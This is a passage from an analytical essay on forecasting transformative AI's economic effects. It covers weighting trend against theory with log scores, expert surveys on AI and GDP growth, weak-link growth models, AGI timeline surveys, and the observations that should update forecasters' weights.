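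In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of another of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so the forecasts can't be settled before late 2028, and some panellists may have lowered theirs for that reason. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who knew the rule, still said 40%. If the answer is yes, his log score will beat the median by 0.67.

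As late as July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was still about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users don't regularly update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

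Within a week, however, the probability on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the seven problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. The traders faced the same difficulty as the economist who had just seen the growth rate double, because one result can't show whether the rate of discovery has changed permanently.

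### When policy or behaviour changes

The best argument for theory comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in Rossi). People make decisions partly in response to policy, so a pattern in past data may disappear when the policy changes.

The standard example is inflation. In the 1960s, low unemployment tended to go with high inflation, and governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which the large statistical models of the time failed to forecast. Forecasters with a theory of how people form expectations could have seen that the old pattern was fragile.

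The same argument applies to AI. Spending on computing power has grown under rules that let companies train models of almost any size. If governments capped the size of training runs, the past growth rate would be a poor guide to future growth. Forecasters would need some idea of how companies would respond, for example by moving abroad or working harder on algorithms.

Policy can also hide a real mechanism. Suppose low unemployment raises inflation, but the central bank always acts in time to prevent the rise. The data will show no link between unemployment and inflation, and a forecaster who concludes that there isn't one will forecast inflation badly if the bank stops acting.

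Hendry and Clements are sceptical of the Lucas critique. They think people may form expectations with crude rules that adapt automatically, so a new policy needn't change behaviour much. They also say there is little evidence that the critique matters in practice. Even where it does, a theory helps only if it is right about the new behaviour. Still, a theory that forecasts less accurately than an assumption of "no change" in ordinary years may be the only guide to a policy nobody has tried. Rossi notes that central banks typically use statistical models for forecasting and behavioural ones for "what if" questions.

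### Five ways to be wrong

Most of the failed forecasts in the earlier sections fit at least one of these descriptions:

- The forecaster took a wrong input from outside the theory, as Hansen did when he relied on population forecasts that missed the baby boom.
- The forecaster ignored or underestimated an offsetting force, as Keynes did when he expected a fifteen-hour week and people chose to buy new products instead.
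- The direction was right but the date was wrong, as when Goldstein expected inflation to build from about 2005 and it surged in 2021.
- The forecaster assumed a return to an old average, as Federal Reserve officials did when they predicted in 2013 that interest rates would soon be back to normal.
- The forecaster extended the wrong trend, as von Foerster did when he projected the population's accelerating growth to infinity.

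The list is more useful before the outcome is known than after, because several of these errors show up early in other data. Hansen's was visible in the number of births by the early 1940s, and von Foerster's in the falling rate of population growth. Assuming a return to an old average produces a run of errors in the same direction. An offsetting force is harder to spot, since the forecaster has to think of it first. A wrong date is the hardest to catch, because a forecast that will come true late looks the same as one that will never come true.

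## Setting the weights in a forecast of transformative AI

Forecasters usually can't tell in advance which method will fail, so it makes sense to combine several and give each a weight. The weights should depend on what they're predicting, because a method that works for chip prices may be useless for wages.

### Splitting the question

Whether AI will transform the economy by some date depends on a chain of four questions: what AI can do, how fast people put it to use, what that does to output, and what the change in output does to jobs, profits and interest rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

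Forecasters who do badly on one link can do well on another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of his fellow panellists forecast a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. He found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

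Yet most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities also expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. A single score for each forecaster would hide this difference. Someone who trusted the company leaders on everything would have predicted AI's test scores well but its effect on jobs badly.

### Turning scores into weights

Suppose a theory and a trend each gave probabilities on five past questions. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual outcome.

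| Question | Theory | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0039 | 0.0432 |

The trend's product is 11 times the theory's. (Log scores give the same answer, since the trend's total is higher by 2.4, or ln 11.) A forecaster who trusted both equally at the start should give the trend a weight of 11/12, or 92%. One who trusted the theory three times as much should divide the 11 by three, which gives the trend a weight of 11/14, or 79%.

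These figures assume that the five questions are independent, but such questions rarely are. If three of them concern the same boom, a method that is wrong about the boom will get all three wrong. A rough correction is to take the square root of the ratio, which treats the five questions as if they were two and a half. This lowers the ratio from 11 to 3.3 and the trend's weight to 77%. No formula gives the right correction, so trying several is worthwhile.

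The grand theorists rarely gave probabilities, so a scorer has to guess them, and the weights are sensitive to the guesses. If the scorer had guessed 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the theory on the three questions it got wrong, the trend's weight would again be 77%, even with no correction for overlap. The weights also depend on how many questions are scored. After the first two, the theory was ahead by 2 to 1.

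### An illustrative forecast

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. The first link is whether, by 2036, AI can do nearly all computer-based work more cheaply than people. The second is whether American economic growth then averages more than 5% over the following five years. The trend in AI's abilities gives the first link a probability of 0.6. A long-wave theorist, who expects the next burst of innovation in the 2040s, gives it 0.1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined probability is

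0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

For the second link, a growth model gives a probability of 0.5 and the historical trend in growth gives 0.05, so weighting them equally gives 0.275. Multiplying the probabilities of the two links gives 0.55 × 0.275, or about 15%. This leaves out the small chance of such growth without the AI.

| Trend's weight, first link | Growth model's weight, second link | Overall chance |
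|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.77 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8% |

Correcting the first weight for overlapping questions barely changes the answer, but the choice of the second weight can nearly triple it. Past scores can't settle the second weight, so the forecaster has to judge the arguments. The historical growth trend has an excellent record, but all of it comes from economies without AI of this kind, and the growth model has no record in economies with such AI either.

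### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what experts think about the second link. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate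 one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario | 80% range, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but expected growth barely above its recent rate of 2.4%. Their most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

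The rapid-scenario figures imply rough probabilities for the second link. Fitting a normal curve to the economists' median and the top of their range gives about a 30% chance of growth above 5% in the late 2040s. The same calculation for the AI experts gives just over 50%. The economists' figure happens to be close to the 0.275 in the example, but the rapid scenario includes capable robots and gives the economy about twenty years to adjust.

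Karger and his colleagues also tested Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3% of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest came from individual economists' own uncertainty. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance but made similar growth forecasts.

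The survey's results call for some caution, since fewer than one in thirty of the experts contacted finished it. It also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them, and economists may have interpreted "rapid" differently. The survey closed before AI's results on famous mathematical problems, so the 14% may be out of date. But if the paper is right about the source of the disagreement, a higher probability of rapid progress wouldn't change economists' growth forecasts very much.

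### Would capable AI make growth explode?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth. They range from Daron Acemoglu's, which works out at about 0.12% of extra growth a year, to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

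Machines need people to run them, so in an ordinary economy each extra machine has fewer workers to go with it and adds less to output. The case for explosive growth is that this limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, including building more machines. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research.

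How much growth speeds up depends on how quickly the machines pay for themselves. Ignoring wear, the growth rate is the share of output that owners reinvest divided by the number of years a machine takes to produce output worth its cost. If owners reinvest half of output, the economy grows by 5% a year when machines take ten years to repay their cost and by 25% when they take two.

Automating only research is less certain to produce an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI research has to keep improving both how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply and what that labour can do. Both must at least double each time total research effort doubles, or the acceleration eventually fades. Efficiency gains act like population growth among researchers. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and growth can't keep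 accelerating however capable those researchers are.

#### Weak links

The growth economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks.

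A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that AI does some share of all work for free and in unlimited amounts, and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

| Share of work that AI does | Output, if workers stay in their remaining tasks | Output, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as high | 1.04 times |
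| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain comes at the end, but the table also shows that weak links don't rule out fast growth. If AI took over half of all work in twenty years, output would grow by an extra 3.5% a year even if none of the displaced workers moved to the remaining work, and by about an extra 7% if they all did. Real gains would be smaller, because AI isn't free or unlimited.

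So the disagreement is largely about speed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data and found that machines' productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports their estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth. Yet Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results from the same model in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

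Faster automation gives very different results. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, because it predicts earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model with bottlenecks in which growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough. A forecaster who accepts weak links therefore still has to predict how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, including physical ones.

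#### Scenarios from both camps

Anton Korinek, who has done much of the work on explosive growth, and Charles Jones, its leading critic, have since worked together on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out the three Anthropic scenarios for 2030 that produced headlines about white-collar jobs. GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year. AI's help with research adds well under 1% to productivity in all three, because research still depends on physical work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

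The scenarios came without probabilities, but a forecaster can assign them. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and, for the extreme scenario, 10%, GDP in 2030 would be 6.7% higher on average, and nearly half of that increase would come from the extreme scenario. A forecaster who rounds a 10% chance down to zero can therefore get the average badly wrong.

Korinek and his colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults separate questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. With the median answers as inputs, the model projected GDP about 8% higher by 2030, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. When Karger's team asked the public directly about growth, the median forecast was no acceleration. The comparison is loose because the samples and questions differ, but it suggests that splitting a question into steps can change the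 answer a lot. A forecaster should probably do it both ways and try to explain any gap.

GDP can also miss a transformation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of GDP, so factories and power plants could multiply while measured growth stayed moderate. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Jones weighed faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction in a 2024 paper, but the scenarios he wrote with Korinek leave out catastrophic risks, so a forecaster who uses them should estimate those risks separately.

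### When AI researchers expect it

The first link has many published forecasts. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the Metaculus forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most things people can, but each forecast defines it differently.

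| Forecasters | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work | If before 2100, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
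| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | If before 2100, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, by four tests | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first two rows show how much wording matters. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The panel's dates also need adjusting because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That makes the chance closer to 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

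Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. AI solved one in less than two years. But this doesn't prove that the researchers are equally wrong about office work, which is messier and harder to check than mathematics.

Lifland and colleagues, who made the AI Futures Project's forecast, also extrapolated several data series to estimate when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Both series come from one company, and neither is long. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work can at least be scored in about a year, when its deadline passes, unless a deliberate slowdown of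 AI voids it.

For 2036, the panel's figures imply a chance of less than 20%, while Metaculus's imply more than 50%. The 0.55 in the example is close to the Metaculus figure. A forecaster who preferred the panel's figures would get an overall chance of about 5% instead of 15%.

### Are past transitions a fair sample?

Many economists expect modest growth because earlier technologies took decades to raise it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes one reason, the "productivity J-curve". Firms must first spend money reorganising their work, and official statistics mostly miss the value of this, so productivity looks weak before it improves. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that slow innovation in one sector holds back sectors that depend on it, and that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade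 or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI but still expects only a modest effect on medium-term growth.

The main objection is that earlier machines always needed people, whereas AI combined with dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution and labour as the bottleneck since. If AI made labour as easy to reproduce as machines, the bottleneck would change again. The closest precedent would be the Industrial Revolution, which did raise growth permanently.

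The estimate depends heavily on which technologies are in the sample. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed record. If the sample is electricity, cars, computers and the internet, none of which permanently raised American growth, the rule gives the next technology a 17% chance of doing so. Adding farming and the Industrial Revolution makes it two successes in six and raises the chance to 38%. The second figure is probably too high, because those two were included for having transformed the economy, while hundreds of forgotten inventions that didn't transform it were left out.

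The past seems to be a better guide to the adoption of AI than to what follows it. Hospitals, courts and building firms still have to change how they work, and there is little reason to expect them to be more willing to do so than they were with computers. But past technologies needed workers, so their history can't show how an economy behaves once most work doesn't. This is a good reason to give past transitions a large weight at the second link in the chain and a smaller one at the third.

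### Jobs, profits and interest rates

Forecasts for the last link should start from a stated growth path, because jobs, profits and interest rates all depend on it. A single statistic may not show how each of these changes. In Karger's rapid scenario, for example, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050, but they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. They attribute roughly half of that decline, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

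The grand theories are more useful for forecasting AI's economic effects than for predicting technology, because they identify forces that push in opposite directions. Economists expect labour's share of output to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Capital's share would rise from 45% to 55%, so Marx's rate of profit would fall only if the ratio of capital to output rose by more than about a fifth. The growth formula r = ρ + θg implies that interest rates would rise by one percentage point if θ is 1 and growth is 3.5% instead of 2.5%. Summers's argument implies a smaller rise if AI moves income towards people who save more.

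The weights below are judgements and a reasonable place to start. Only those in the first column draw on much of a track record. "Trend" includes an assumption of no change, and theory gets the remaining weight.

| Link | Weight on trend, two years ahead | Weight on trend, ten years ahead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 0.9 | 0.9 | Theories of capitalism have been poor at predicting technology |
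| How fast people use it | 0.8 | 0.7 | Past adoption is relevant, but AI may spread faster |
| Output, if AI becomes very capable | 0.9 | 0.5 | The income trend has no record under these conditions |
| Jobs, if growth changes | 0.9 | 0.5 | Employment has always recovered, but people were always needed |
| Profits and interest rates, if growth changes | 0.8 | 0.4 | "No change" wins in the short run, but both depend on growth |

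### Mistakes to avoid

Using one weight throughout can produce a large error. In the example, a forecaster who gave trends 0.9 at both links would get a 5% chance of growth above 5%, a third of the earlier answer. The first trend was given 0.9 because it had predicted AI's abilities well, which is no reason to trust a different trend about the economy.

Double counting is harder to notice. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the AI Futures Project, Cotra and Davidson, so their forecasts are not three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the report triples the odds of fast progress over slow progress. A forecaster who started at 20% for fast progress should move to 43%. Counting the report three times would multiply the odds by 27 and give 87%.

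A similar calculation shows how much a forecaster can raise a trend's score by choosing its start date after the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 could have started METR's series in 2019, 2023 or 2024, had no reason to prefer any of them, and the three versions gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to what happened. The fair score for "the trend" uses their average, 0.37. Using 0.7 instead adds 0.65 to the log score, which nearly doubles the trend's weight relative to a rival's.

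Splitting the question also makes it easy to underestimate the overall chance. Five links at 70% each give an overall chance of only 17%. That is correct if each 70% already assumes that the earlier links have come true. But if AI can do almost any job, firms have strong reasons to adopt it, so the later probabilities should often be higher than they first seem.

### What should change the weights

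The most useful observations are those for which rival methods give different forecasts. Money, chips and energy are flowing into AI. Korinek lists such flows among the early symptoms of a take-off, but they would also come before a crash. The thresholds below for AI use and productivity come from the economists' forecasts for 2030 in Karger's rapid scenario.

| Observation | What it should do |
|---|---|
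| No AI that can replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027 | Lower the weight on models in which AI speeds up its own development |
| AI does messy work about as well as it does on tests | Raise the weight on the time-horizon trend |
| AI assists with a quarter of American working hours before 2030 | Lower the weight on the slow adoption of past technologies |
| Total factor productivity grows by 2% a year for several years | Raise the weight on growth models |
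| Robots do unfamiliar physical jobs cheaply | Lower the weight on bottleneck arguments |

The same arithmetic as before gives the size of each change. If the growth model gave growth above 5% a probability of 0.5 and the historical trend gave it 0.05, seeing such growth would raise the model's weight from 50% to 91%. Not seeing it would lower the weight from 50% to only 34%, because the model also gave that outcome a probability of 0.5.

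Ordinary statistics from the next year or so should change the weights very little. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. If the growth model puts the chance of a quiet 2027 at 90% and the historical trend puts it at 95%, a quiet year lowers the model's weight from 50% to 49%.

A forecaster also has to check that the condition was met. If growth is still 2% in 2036 and AI can't yet do most computer-based work, the forecast about capability has failed, but the growth model remains untested. Unless the model's supporters say beforehand how capable AI must be for the test to count, they could keep saying it is untested forever, much as Marx's followers can always point to counteracting forces.
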